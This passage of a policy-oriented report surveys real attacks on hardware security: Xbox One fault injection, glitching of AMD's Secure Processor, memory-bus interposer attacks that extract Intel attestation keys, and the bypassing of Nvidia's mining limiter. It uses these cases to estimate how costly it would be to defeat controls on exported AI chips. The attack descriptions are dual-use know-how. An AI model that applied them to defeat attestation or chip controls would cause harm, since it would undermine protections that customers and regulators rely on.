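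The Xbox One attack is a form of fault injection that uses two very short voltage drops during a single start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the first drop stops the security processor from switching on its memory protection, which would have confined any faulty code to a small area. The second makes the processor run data the attacker supplied. Both drops happen before the chip derives its keys or checks a signature, so the attacker controls everything that follows. Gaasedelen could decrypt every stage of the firmware, and an update cannot repair the flaw.

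The attack also gets around the careful handling of the global key. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed but second-hand summary of the talk, Gaasedelen could make the chip's encryption unit decrypt data for him. An attacker who can do this can use a key without reading it. One modified console could then decrypt a game for everybody, as one broken disc player can do for a film. Microsoft could prevent this for a future game only by not releasing it for the early consoles, much as DirecTV stopped serving its old cards.

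#### What it took to find

The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen began early in 2024 and had never carried out a glitching attack before. Microsoft had disabled the diagnostic codes that helped hackers of the previous model, the Xbox 360. It had also inserted 37 pauses of random length throughout the start-up sequence, so the right moment for a glitch changed every time. Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments to follow what the chip was doing. He also used AI tools to write emulators of the boot ROM to rehearse attacks on.

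The search took campaigns of between 100,000 and several million automatic restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering. These restarts wore out several of the researcher's storage chips. Even so, identifying the attack required only about two years of one person's work, ordinary laboratory instruments and a supply of old consoles.

#### What each further console needs

According to The CyberSec Guru, the Xbox One hack requires a cheap microcontroller, a transistor, three or four wires and basic soldering skill. The installer also has to remove some capacitors from the circuit board. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* confirms that the hack involves soldering and removing capacitors, and predicts that this will discourage many owners.

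The two voltage drops must then succeed again whenever the owner wants to start the console with unsigned software. Reports of how often they do vary widely:

| Source | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor Engineering | About 1 in 100 for each voltage drop, so about 1 in 10,000 for both |
| The CyberSec Guru | A success within 1 to 30 minutes |
| iGuides | About 1 success in a million starts |

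The figure of one in a million comes from iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали*, a Russian news report. At that success rate, the attack would need more than 550 attempts a second to succeed every 30 minutes. At one in 10,000, it would need five or six a second, which is possible if a failed attempt ends early in the start-up. iGuides may have confused the finished attack's success rate with the millions of restarts made while searching for it.

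Gaasedelen expected that others could tune the attack to work within seconds. Owners might have accepted a longer wait anyway. For almost six years, the only way to modify an Xbox 360 was a glitching method that needed several minutes for a successful start, according to PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details*. 3DTested noted in *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that a mod chip could also automate Bliss.

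#### Which consoles it covers

Bliss works on the original 2013 Xbox One, though perhaps not on every unit. The CyberSec Guru reports that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had enabled monitors on the chip that detect sudden voltage drops. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, who had watched the talk, said the first chips already had these monitors, but Microsoft had not finished debugging them when it began selling the console.

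The later Xbox One S and Xbox One X split the security processor's work between two cores. A slide in *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against glitching among the Xbox One X's features. Gaasedelen suspected that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but he had not tried it and had no plans to. For now, the break works on only one early part of the fleet, and an attacker who wanted to break the rest would have to run a new search.

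### How well the Xbox design worked

The Xbox One lasted much longer than other consoles before somebody publicly broke it.

| Console | Launch | First public break | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Within three months | Under three months |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | By 2016 | About three years at most |
| Switch | March 2017 | January 2018 | About ten months |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Early 2026 | Over twelve years |

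The PlayStation 4 date comes from Kotaku. Chen counted that console as uncracked in 2019, so the two must have defined a break differently. The Xbox One's record does not depend on the definition. By the time of Gaasedelen's talk, its successor had been on sale for more than five years, and Microsoft had sold nearly all the Xbox One games it ever would.

On early consoles, the cost target of $600 no longer holds. Suppose Gaasedelen's two years of work were worth $500,000 and a fitted mod chip costs $100. Both figures are guesses, and the first is generous. Spread over 1,000 consoles, the work adds $500 to the $100 chip, so the average cost falls below $600 once more than 1,000 owners have bought one. A seller would reach that number quickly if there were any demand.

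Demand for an Xbox One hack may be low. 3DTested expects little interest even in emulating the console on a PC, because most of its games already run there in better quality. The security target was based on ten games being worth $600 to a pirate. If the same ten now sell second-hand for $10 each, a hack saves the owner only $100, which barely covers even a cheap mod chip. The design only had to keep the cost of an attack above $600 while the games were worth that much.

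According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, a hack does less economic damage if it needs a mod chip or comes late. Bliss, the Xbox One attack, needs a mod chip and came late, whereas the Switch flaw came early and needed no mod chip. The Xbox One design succeeded as a way of protecting game sales.

#### Whether anyone was trying

A chip that goes years without being hacked may be hard to attack, or few people may have wanted to attack it. Since 2016, Xbox One owners have been able to pay for a developer mode that lets them install their own programs, including emulators of older consoles. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, puts the price at $19 and argues that developer mode removed much of the reason for hacking the console. Hobbyists had a legal way to do what they wanted, and pirates could get the same games on a PC. The blogger adds that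 Microsoft later restricted what people could run in developer mode, apparently under pressure from Nintendo, but by then most of the hackers had lost interest.

Kotaku repeats the argument about developer mode and adds that the PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one. Nobody seems to have measured how much hacking effort either console attracted, so the argument is an informed guess by people who follow the subject. Gaasedelen's own work gives it some support. He worked alone, was new to glitching, and needed about two years, which suggests that several capable teams working from the start could have hacked the console well before 2026. But he was also an experienced reverse engineer, and he had AI tools and cheap glitching equipment that nobody had in 2013.

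The Switch is a poor control for this question. Its hackers also wanted to run Linux and homemade programs, and it had no public developer mode, but its boot ROM contained an ordinary programming error that would have been easy to exploit on any popular console. Microsoft's boot ROM apparently had no such error. The comparison does support the claim that careful boot code prevents the cheapest attacks, which need no soldering and can be copied for free.

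Owners of export-controlled accelerators would have a stronger incentive to break the chips' security than Xbox One owners did. They want the computing power, and an official mode that let them run whatever they liked would defeat the purpose of the control. They could also afford to start work as soon as the first chips arrived, since two years of one specialist's time would cost much less than even a hundred such chips. Against these owners, the useful parts of Microsoft's design are those that made the attack harder to repeat on a second console or a later revision: the need for soldering and repeated glitches, and the monitors that confined the break to early hardware.

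Finding attacks on consoles may also be getting easier. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) describes amateurs using AI tools to take games apart and get around console restrictions. Microsoft has responded with a division called Xbox Labs, which Barr interprets as an attempt to profit from modification instead of fighting it. A console maker can do this because it can earn money from an open machine in other ways.

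## Attestation keys in AMD and Intel server processors

Unlike a console, which only has to check its own software, a processor in a rented server must also prove to a remote customer that it is genuine and that the cloud company cannot read the customer's data. It does this by attestation, sending a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it has loaded. The customer cannot inspect the machine and must rely on the signature, so anyone who extracts the signing key from one processor can send the same statement from a computer with no protection.

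### How a processor vouches for itself

AMD and Intel sell server processors that encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. The encryption keys stay inside the processor, where the cloud company's administrators can't access them. AMD's version is called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). Intel has Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect part of a program, called an enclave, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine.

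Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe attestation under SEV-SNP, the latest form of AMD's system:

1. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, measures the virtual machine when it starts. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The virtual machine requests a report. The Secure Processor fills in the measurement and details of the host, and signs the report with a key that belongs to that one chip.
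3. The customer uses the chip's identifier to download a certificate for the key from AMD's server, and checks that AMD signed it.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the virtual machine its passwords and data.

On Intel's processors, an enclave that Intel wrote signs the report, and Intel calls the signed report a quote. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also issue reports. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks a TDX quote together with a GPU report, and the GPU releases the session keys only if the whole chain is valid. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, combines the GPU's and processor's evidence in one report.

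None of these checks shows the customer where the signing key is. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this with an emulator in *SoK*, a 2022 survey of attacks on SGX also known as SGX.Fail. Given one leaked Intel key, the emulator runs enclaves unprotected on AMD, ARM or Apple processors and signs their quotes as if they ran on a genuine Intel chip.

In the formula F + cN, F includes the cost of extracting that key, and N is the number of fake machines. The cost c of adding another fake machine is close to zero, even though every processor has its own key. *TEE Chip Attacks*, an online note on the cost of invasive attacks, quotes the usual advice to designers to keep the value of breaking one chip below the cost of the attack. Attestation makes that difficult, because one chip's key is worth as much as all the data that deceived customers will send. The note includes a guess that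 an invasive attack on a modern processor might cost about $1 million, and adds that nobody is known to have published such an attack with its price. Spread over 10,000 fake machines, $1 million is $100 each, and the published attacks cost far less than $1 million.

### A $42 attack on AMD's Secure Processor

Buhren and Krachenfels used fault injection against the Secure Processor's boot ROM. They briefly lowered the supply voltage while the boot ROM was checking AMD's public key, which made it accept their key instead. The Secure Processor then ran any firmware they had signed. Besides the server, they needed a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a flash-memory programmer that cost about $12.

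The researchers tested one chip from each of the three generations that supported SEV (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3), and the attack worked on all three. Each chip needed its own tuning. They spent about half an hour per chip narrowing the range of settings by hand, and an automatic search then found a first success in under six hours. With the refined settings, each attempt took a little over three seconds, and a success took an average of 13.5 minutes on the oldest chip and 46.5 minutes on the newest. To prove they had extracted the keys, they used them to sign the title of their paper and published the signed title, which anyone could check against AMD's server. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

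The same glitch has two uses that take very different amounts of effort. An attacker can load altered firmware on the server that holds the victim's data, and that firmware will ignore the customer's ban on debugging and decrypt the memory on request. This requires opening that server and repeating the glitch every time it starts.

Alternatively, the attacker can buy any suitable AMD processor and extract its key without touching the victim's server. With a forged report, someone who can use the cloud company's management tools can have the victim's virtual machine moved under the control of malicious software. For versions of SEV before SEV-SNP, the purchased chip must be the same generation as the victim's.

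### Keys that depend on the firmware version

In the original SEV, each chip signed with one key for its whole life, and nobody could revoke it. Buhren and colleagues showed in 2019 that a firmware flaw in Zen 1 chips exposed these keys. AMD could repair the firmware, but a stolen key still worked. SEV-SNP therefore introduced a signing key that changes with the firmware version.

Each chip has a secret burnt into its fuses, from which the boot ROM calculates a starting value, S₂₅₅. It then applies a hash function again and again:

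S₂₅₅ → S₂₅₄ → … → S₆ → S₅ → S₄ → … → S₀

Firmware version 5 receives S₅, and the chip derives its signing key from that value. Hashing S₅ gives S₄, but hashing cannot be reversed to get S₆. If a thief exploits a flaw in version 5 to steal S₅, AMD can fix the flaw in version 6, and updated chips will sign with a key derived from S₆, which the thief cannot calculate. This protects customers from the stolen value only if they require version 6 or later. The real chip uses several version numbers in turn to derive the key, including those of the start-up firmware and the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

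The glitch defeated this scheme because it happened before the hashing. The boot ROM starts at S₂₅₅ and hashes down to the version number in the header of the program it is about to load. AMD's signature covers the header, so normally nobody can change that number. Once the boot ROM accepted the attackers' key, they could set the number to 255, the highest possible. They could then calculate their Zen 3 chip's keys for every firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet written. A forged report from that chip will therefore pass even if customers always require the newest firmware.

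Version-based keys can therefore repair a flaw in firmware that receives its secret from a sound boot ROM, but not a flaw in the boot ROM itself, because the boot ROM has access to the top of the chain and AMD cannot update it.

Buhren and Krachenfels proposed replacing the version number with a hash of the program. An attacker's program would then receive a secret that matched only that program, and customers would reject its signature. But every update would change the key, even one that fixed no security problem, and a chip could no longer sign as an older version for customers who had not yet moved to the new one. The two researchers also suggested voltage monitors like those in smartcards, but warned that a particular monitor might miss some glitches and that electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without changing the supply voltage.

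A flawed signature check can make version numbers unreliable even without a glitch. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's microcode signature check used an insecure hash, which allowed malicious microcode to load under SEV-SNP. Since the chip's key depends on the microcode's version number, not its contents, forged microcode with an acceptable number would presumably have received an acceptable key.

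### Reading keys from the memory bus

In 2025, three attacks targeted the wires between the processor and its memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. A predecessor, BadRAM, appeared in 2024.

| Attack | Processors | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
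| WireTap (2025) | Intel, DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's key for certifying attestation |

DDR5 is the newer generation of memory module. The price for BadRAM comes from SecurityWeek, and the price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses lead to the same memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, which lasted about a year. Battering RAM creates the overlap while the machine is running, and TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, reports that it defeats the firmware defences built against BadRAM.

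WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, without changing it. Intel's server processors encrypt everything they write to memory, but deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary matching encrypted bytes to values. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail, SGX on desktop processors had stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

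An attacker can use the dictionary to steal a signing key. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, the signature scheme attacked in EUCLEAK, in which leaking the random number k used for one signature reveals the private key. While signing, the processor reads entries from a table, and its choice of entries depends on k. Chuang and colleagues recognised the entries by their encrypted form, worked out k, and recovered the key from a single signature.

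Published estimates had put the cost of equipment for such work at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, using tweezers, a soldering iron and obsolete logic analysers, which record digital signals. The attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An outsider would find that control hard to get, but the machine's owner already has it. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that WireTap took 45 minutes to extract a key.

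TEE.fail extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend, from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. The team then certified its own attestation keys and signed whatever reports it wanted. *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for digital credentials that relies on attestation, accepts that extracting keys this way "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

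#### What happened to Nvidia's attestation

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel quote, so they did not have to break an Nvidia chip. They tried this on dstack, a toolkit for running applications under TDX, with a service for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without protection.

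The GPU's report shows that a real GPU is in protected mode somewhere. Trusted software on the processor has to confirm that this GPU is in the machine the customer is talking to, and a forged processor quote removes that assurance. Controls on AI chips that use the same two-part check would have the same weakness, even if the GPU's own key stayed secure. A verifier that recorded the identity of every GPU might at least notice when one GPU's reports were used for many machines.

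#### AMD's key stayed on the chip

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption program, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on AMD Zen 5 processors. Those keys belong to the customer and are separate from the chip's attestation key. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists attestation keys from both Intel and AMD among the attack's results, which is more than the paper claims for AMD. AMD's Secure Processor handles the attestation key in its own memory on the chip, which is probably why an interposer cannot see it, whereas Intel's certification key passed through ordinary memory. Keeping the key on the chip seems to block this route, but it did not stop the 2021 glitch attack.

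#### Why Intel cannot patch it

Intel (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as vulnerable to TEE.fail, and repeats that it does not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption. Checking the version number therefore does not help, because the newest version is also vulnerable. Customers can refuse individual keys they know to be stolen, or refuse whole generations of processors, which also excludes every uncompromised machine in those generations.

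### How long verifiers accepted flawed machines

When microcode can fix a flaw, Intel has a procedure called TCB recovery. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the set of parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel issues new microcode and then changes its attestation service to report machines without it as out of date instead of trusted. The service that relies on the attestation decides whether to accept an out-of-date machine.

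The microcode reaches owners slowly. SGX must stay secure even if the operating system is hostile, so the update comes in the BIOS, the motherboard's start-up software. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and compared the dates with those of six serious SGX flaws. Manufacturers took about 52 days after a flaw became public to release updates for half of their products. Owners then had to install the update by hand, and van Schaik and colleagues suspect that many never did.

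Intel also waits, perhaps because an immediate change would lock out owners whose motherboard maker has not yet released an update. Researchers published the ÆPIC Leak flaw in August 2022. Intel first planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, then moved the date up to 29 November 2022, except for some popular servers and desktops, which had to wait until January 2023. Intel's service kept reporting vulnerable machines as trusted until the recovery covered them.

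Van Schaik and colleagues used that gap against the Secret Network, a blockchain that kept its contracts private with SGX and had a market value of about $150 million. They registered a vulnerable server as a node, and the network placed a copy of its master secret in the server's enclave. They extracted the secret and could then decrypt every contract on the network, although they tested this only on their own transactions. Each node had its own attestation key, but all nodes held the same master secret. The network has since stopped accepting machines with that flaw. Its design makes the master secret hard to change, and a new one would not protect transactions encrypted under the old one. TEE.fail later obtained the master secret again by a different method.

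PowerDVD, the only licensed program for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC, deliberately accepted out-of-date machines because its maker could hardly tell film buyers to update their BIOS before watching a disc. Van Schaik and colleagues used keys from vulnerable processors to extract the keys for AACS 2, the successor to the disc encryption that SlySoft repeatedly broke. They expected PowerDVD to keep accepting such machines even after they reported the problem.

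#### Lists of stolen keys

Refusing individual keys can conflict with protecting the owner's privacy. The attestation scheme that van Schaik and colleagues studied uses group signatures, which prove that some genuine Intel processor signed a message without showing which one. In the scheme's most private mode, a verifier therefore cannot tell whether a thousand machines are using the same stolen key.

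To exclude stolen keys, each attestation has to include a check against every key on the revocation list, so attestation takes longer as the list grows. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that an attacker who extracted and published the keys of 720,000 processors in one group would make attestation take about an hour for everyone else in it. They estimated that this would cost $36 million, or $50 per processor. At the same five milliseconds per key, a list of 10,000 stolen keys would add 50 seconds to each attestation. An attestation scheme for a few hundred thousand accelerators could tolerate that delay, or avoid it by giving up the owners' anonymity, as AMD's chip-specific certificates do.

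### Remote verifiers and chips that check themselves

Like the AACS authority, a remote verifier can withhold things such as passwords or data sets from any processor it no longer trusts. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to require evidence that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on a list of known ones. Such a list makes one stolen key much less useful, because a processor that an attacker bought privately is not on it. But the services must then trust someone to say where the listed processors are, and many had adopted attestation to avoid trusting whoever ran the machines.

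A government could keep a similar list of exported AI chips and demand a separate signed report from each. An owner who wanted 10,000 chips to send false reports would then need all 10,000 keys, so the work per chip would matter again. If each chip took as long as Buhren and Krachenfels's Zen 3 processor, it would need up to four hours of preparation and an average of 46.5 minutes of glitching. The whole fleet would take up to 40,000 hours of skilled work, or about 22 person-years, and 7,750 hours of unattended machine time. At TEE.fail's three minutes per key, the attack would take 500 hours for the fleet, not counting the time to fit and remove the interposer. A state could afford either attack on a fleet worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

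*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a use of attestation in which AI chips would log their activity for inspectors. It says such built-in features are likely to be circumventable until research makes substantial progress, and warns that states may have to replace insecure chips. A state that owns its data centres has the physical access and kernel control that the TEE.fail attack requires.

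A chip that only checks itself, without reporting to anyone, is harder to repair. It might refuse to run unsigned firmware, or slow down unless it finds a valid licence. An attacker only has to defeat the check on that chip, as Buhren and Krachenfels did with their altered firmware, and doesn't need to steal a key. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, each chip needs its own glitching hardware, as on the Xbox One. Controllers for 10,000 chips, at $30 each, would cost $300,000.

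On the other hand, nobody can withhold anything from such a chip, and anti-rollback fuses do not help if its owner never installs an update. A flaw found five years after the sale works on every unpatched chip of that type, and the maker may never learn how many owners have used it. Expiring licences would help only if the attacker could not also bypass the licence check.

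## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling a graphics card that slowed down when its owner used it to mine cryptocurrency. The card detected mining on its own, without sending reports or needing anything from Nvidia after the sale. This is a close precedent for a usage restriction on AI chips, because Nvidia also makes AI chips and the owners kept the cards in their own homes and warehouses. The owners could also profit directly from removing the restriction.

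At the time, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid people called miners to run a repetitive calculation that kept its records secure. Graphics cards did this well, and miners bought so many that gamers could hardly find one at the list price. A card's mining speed, or hash rate, is the number of these calculations it does per second, measured in millions (MH/s).

*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a post on Nvidia's blog, announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. A driver is the software that connects the operating system to the card. Nvidia launched a line of mining cards without display outputs at the same time, so the limiter also steered miners towards a separate product.

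Broekhuijsen reported in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* that the RTX 3060 could still earn up to $7 a day from mining. At that rate, a card bought at the $329 list price would have paid for itself in 47 days, before electricity costs.

### How the limiter worked

A limit that exists only in a driver is weak because the computer's owner can alter or replace the driver. Nvidia addressed this with what it called a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (the firmware that starts the card). PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that Nvidia first said nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter, then narrowed the claim to "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver."

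Nvidia did not publish the details of the limit. The driver probably detected the mining calculation, and the chip and its firmware probably ran at full speed only with a driver that passed the handshake. Nvidia signs the firmware, so an owner could not simply load an altered version.

This arrangement has two weak points. The handshake can confirm that a driver comes from Nvidia, but a genuine Nvidia driver might not contain the limiter. Detection relies on a pattern of work, which the author of a mining program can change. Miners never had to open a card or find a flaw in its start-up code like the one in the Switch.

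### Nvidia's own driver

The limit's first weak point mattered after about three weeks, when Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, in March 2021 to developers and people trying out early versions of Windows. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the driver lacked the complete throttling code, and two German websites found that the RTX 3060 mined at full speed with it. Nvidia confirmed that it had accidentally included code meant for internal use and withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation.

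Nvidia had therefore mistakenly done all the work of identifying the attack. The owner of each further card had to install a free driver. According to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*, the driver was enough for a computer with one card, and miners with several cards in one machine got round the limiter with dummy HDMI plugs, which make a card behave as if a monitor were connected.

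Nvidia responded with a hardware revision. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May had an updated limiter and required a driver newer than version 470.05. Like an anti-rollback fuse, this requirement blocked the older driver, but only on cards that Nvidia had not yet sold. Months later, the release notes of a popular mining program still described the original RTX 3060 with driver 470.05 as needing no unlocking.

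In late May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Their boxes carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards already sold kept their full speed. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, its most expensive card of that generation at the time. Anyone willing to pay for an older or more expensive card could therefore avoid the limiter without having to bypass it.

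### Partial recovery by mining software

The next bypass came from companies that write mining programs. On 15 August 2021, the developer NebuTech released a version of its program NBMiner that recovered part of the lost speed on LHR cards, and a November update recovered a little more. 2Miners, a pool through which miners combine their work, tested the program on the RTX 3080 Ti.

| Software | Hash rate | Share of full speed |
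|---|---|---|
| Limiter working | 64 MH/s | 55% |
| NBMiner, August 2021 | 77 to 78 MH/s | 67% |
| NBMiner, November 2021 | 83 to 85 MH/s | 72% |
| NBMiner, May 2022 | 115 to 116 MH/s | 100% |

2Miners had an interest in good results, because a pool earns more when its members mine more, but its figures are close to what others reported. They also show that "70% unlocked", the usual description in 2021, overstated the gain. The limiter had cut this card's hash rate by 52 MH/s. The August version restored about a quarter of that, and the November version less than two fifths.

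NebuTech's programmers spent time identifying a bypass, as did those at NiceHash, a mining company whose program reached a similar speed that August. Developers of mining programs usually keep a small share of what their users mine, so they could recover the expense of this work from thousands of customers without charging for the bypass. To use it on another card, the owner only had to download the program. The release notes in NebuTech's *Releases* mention faults in which the program failed to detect that the limiter had engaged. The program seems to have adjusted its workload to stay below the point where the limiter engaged.

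Other miners left the limiter in place and mined another cryptocurrency alongside Ethereum. The limiter slowed only Ethereum and a few similar coins, so mining the second coin used the capacity left idle. A restriction that targets one kind of work will generally leave capacity free for other kinds, and preventing this means slowing work that the maker wants to permit.

### The theft and the million-dollar price

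In late February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had employee credentials and some proprietary information. In a message quoted by Sophos, the group threatened to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia issued firmware removing the limiter from every 30-series card. It later also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source.

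According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, Lapsus$ was also selling its own bypass, a driver rebuilt from the stolen source code without the limiter, first for $10 and then for $1 million. Anyone who bought the file for $10 could have passed it on to other miners, which may be why the group began asking for one large payment.

Nvidia's engineers had already done the technical work when they wrote the limiter, so Lapsus$ only had to break in. If the rebuilt driver worked as claimed, removing the limit from the next card would again have required only installing the driver.

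Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022) doubted that even a large mining operation would pay, since free programs already recovered part of the speed and Ethereum planned to stop using miners that year. Suppose a card earned $5 a day at full speed. The free software gave 72% of that, so a complete bypass was worth another $1.40 a day. A miner with 1,000 cards would have needed almost two years to earn back $1 million. A miner with 10,000 cards would have needed 71 days, and a bypass that didn't cost $1 million appeared after little more than two months.

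The theft may matter more for chips that had no mining limiter. SemiAnalysis reported that the published files included source code for Nvidia's data-centre and AI drivers, and that the group claimed to hold details of Falcon, the security processor in Nvidia's GPUs. Smartcard evaluators rate an attack as harder if it requires inside knowledge of the design, because that knowledge is hard to get. One network intrusion can supply it for a whole product range, and anyone who downloads the published files then has it too.

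### The full bypass

On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program restored the full mining speed of most LHR cards. NebuTech released its own full unlock the next day. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* lists two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which Nvidia had launched early that year with a third version of the limiter. Within about two weeks, both companies' programs reached 90% of full speed on those two cards.

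NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to make the bypass harder for Nvidia to fix, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggested. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the stolen source code had helped. Secrecy did not make the bypass harder to repeat, because customers needed only the program.

| Date | Bypass | Who paid to find it | What the next card cost |
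|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's test driver | Nvidia, by mistake | Installing a driver, sometimes a dummy plug |
| August 2021 | Partial unlock | NebuTech and NiceHash | A download |
| March 2022 | Driver rebuilt from stolen code | Nvidia's engineers and the thieves | Installing a driver, after paying the thieves |
| May 2022 | Full unlock | NiceHash and NebuTech | A download, sometimes an older driver |

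The full unlock took a little over eleven months from the first LHR cards. Nobody has published what it cost to find.

Nvidia responded later in May with driver 512.95, which stopped the unlockers from working. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that committed miners would stay on the previous driver, and NebuTech's release notes told them to do so. NebuTech then extended its unlocker to older drivers, giving miners more versions to choose from. The fix affected miners who also played games most, because new games increasingly need new drivers, while machines used only for mining had no reason to update.

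A reader of Tom's Hardware suggested hiding a firmware update in the driver package, and another objected that a failed firmware update can ruin a good card. The update would also have reached only owners who installed the package. Nvidia had no way to refuse service to the others, because the Ethereum network accepted and paid for work from any card. Unlike a disc player, which needs a valid key for each new film, an unlocked card needed nothing more from Nvidia to keep mining.

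### What Nvidia had at stake

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia released drivers without the limiter and did not mention the change in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) called this a last attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found that explanation implausible because mining was no longer profitable at any speed, leaving few miners to sell to, and this seems the better reading.

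Nvidia lost at most some goodwill and some sales of mining cards when the limiter failed, since it received the same price for a card whether a gamer or a miner bought it. This probably explains its modest response. It revised the limiter for new models and issued one driver against the full unlock, but left alone the cards it had already sold. A company that could lose its permission to export if a restriction failed would have reason to spend far more on the design.

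The limiter also provides little evidence of how well a restriction would work against a state. Nvidia meant it to make cards less attractive to miners, who compare cards by their earnings, and even a partial limit did that for a while. A state that wants computing power might accept a partial bypass and make up the difference with more chips. 10,000 chips running at 72% of full speed do the work of 7,200 unlimited ones.

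Small software companies defeated the limiter without laboratory equipment, so its failure does not show how much a state would have to spend to defeat a chip whose checks are part of the circuit and do not depend on a driver. The failure is stronger evidence about restrictions that also rely on software the owner can choose not to update.

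## How fast accelerators can be physically modified

Miners removed Nvidia's limiter by downloading a program. If the restriction is part of the chip's circuits and every chip has its own key, the owner may have to work on each chip separately, in which case the attack can go no faster than a workshop can modify chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

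### Machine hours and ruined chips

Let N be the number of working chips the attacker wants and y the yield, the share of chips that still work after the modification. Each chip occupies a machine for h hours, and the attacker has S machines, or stations, that each run for H hours a year. To end up with N working chips the attacker has to start with N/y, so the time in years is

**T = (N / y) × h / (S × H)**

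Suppose the attacker wants 10,000 working chips, the yield is 80%, and each chip takes 20 hours on one of ten stations that each run 6,000 hours a year. The attacker has to process 12,500 chips, which takes 250,000 station hours, or 4.2 years with all ten running. The work ruins 2,500 chips, a loss of $75 million at $30,000 each. These inputs are illustrative, and the table varies them one at a time.

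| Change to the example | Time | Ruined chips | Cost of ruined chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | 2,500 | $75 million |
| 1 hour per chip | 11 weeks | 2,500 | $75 million |
| 100 hours per chip | 21 years | 2,500 | $75 million |
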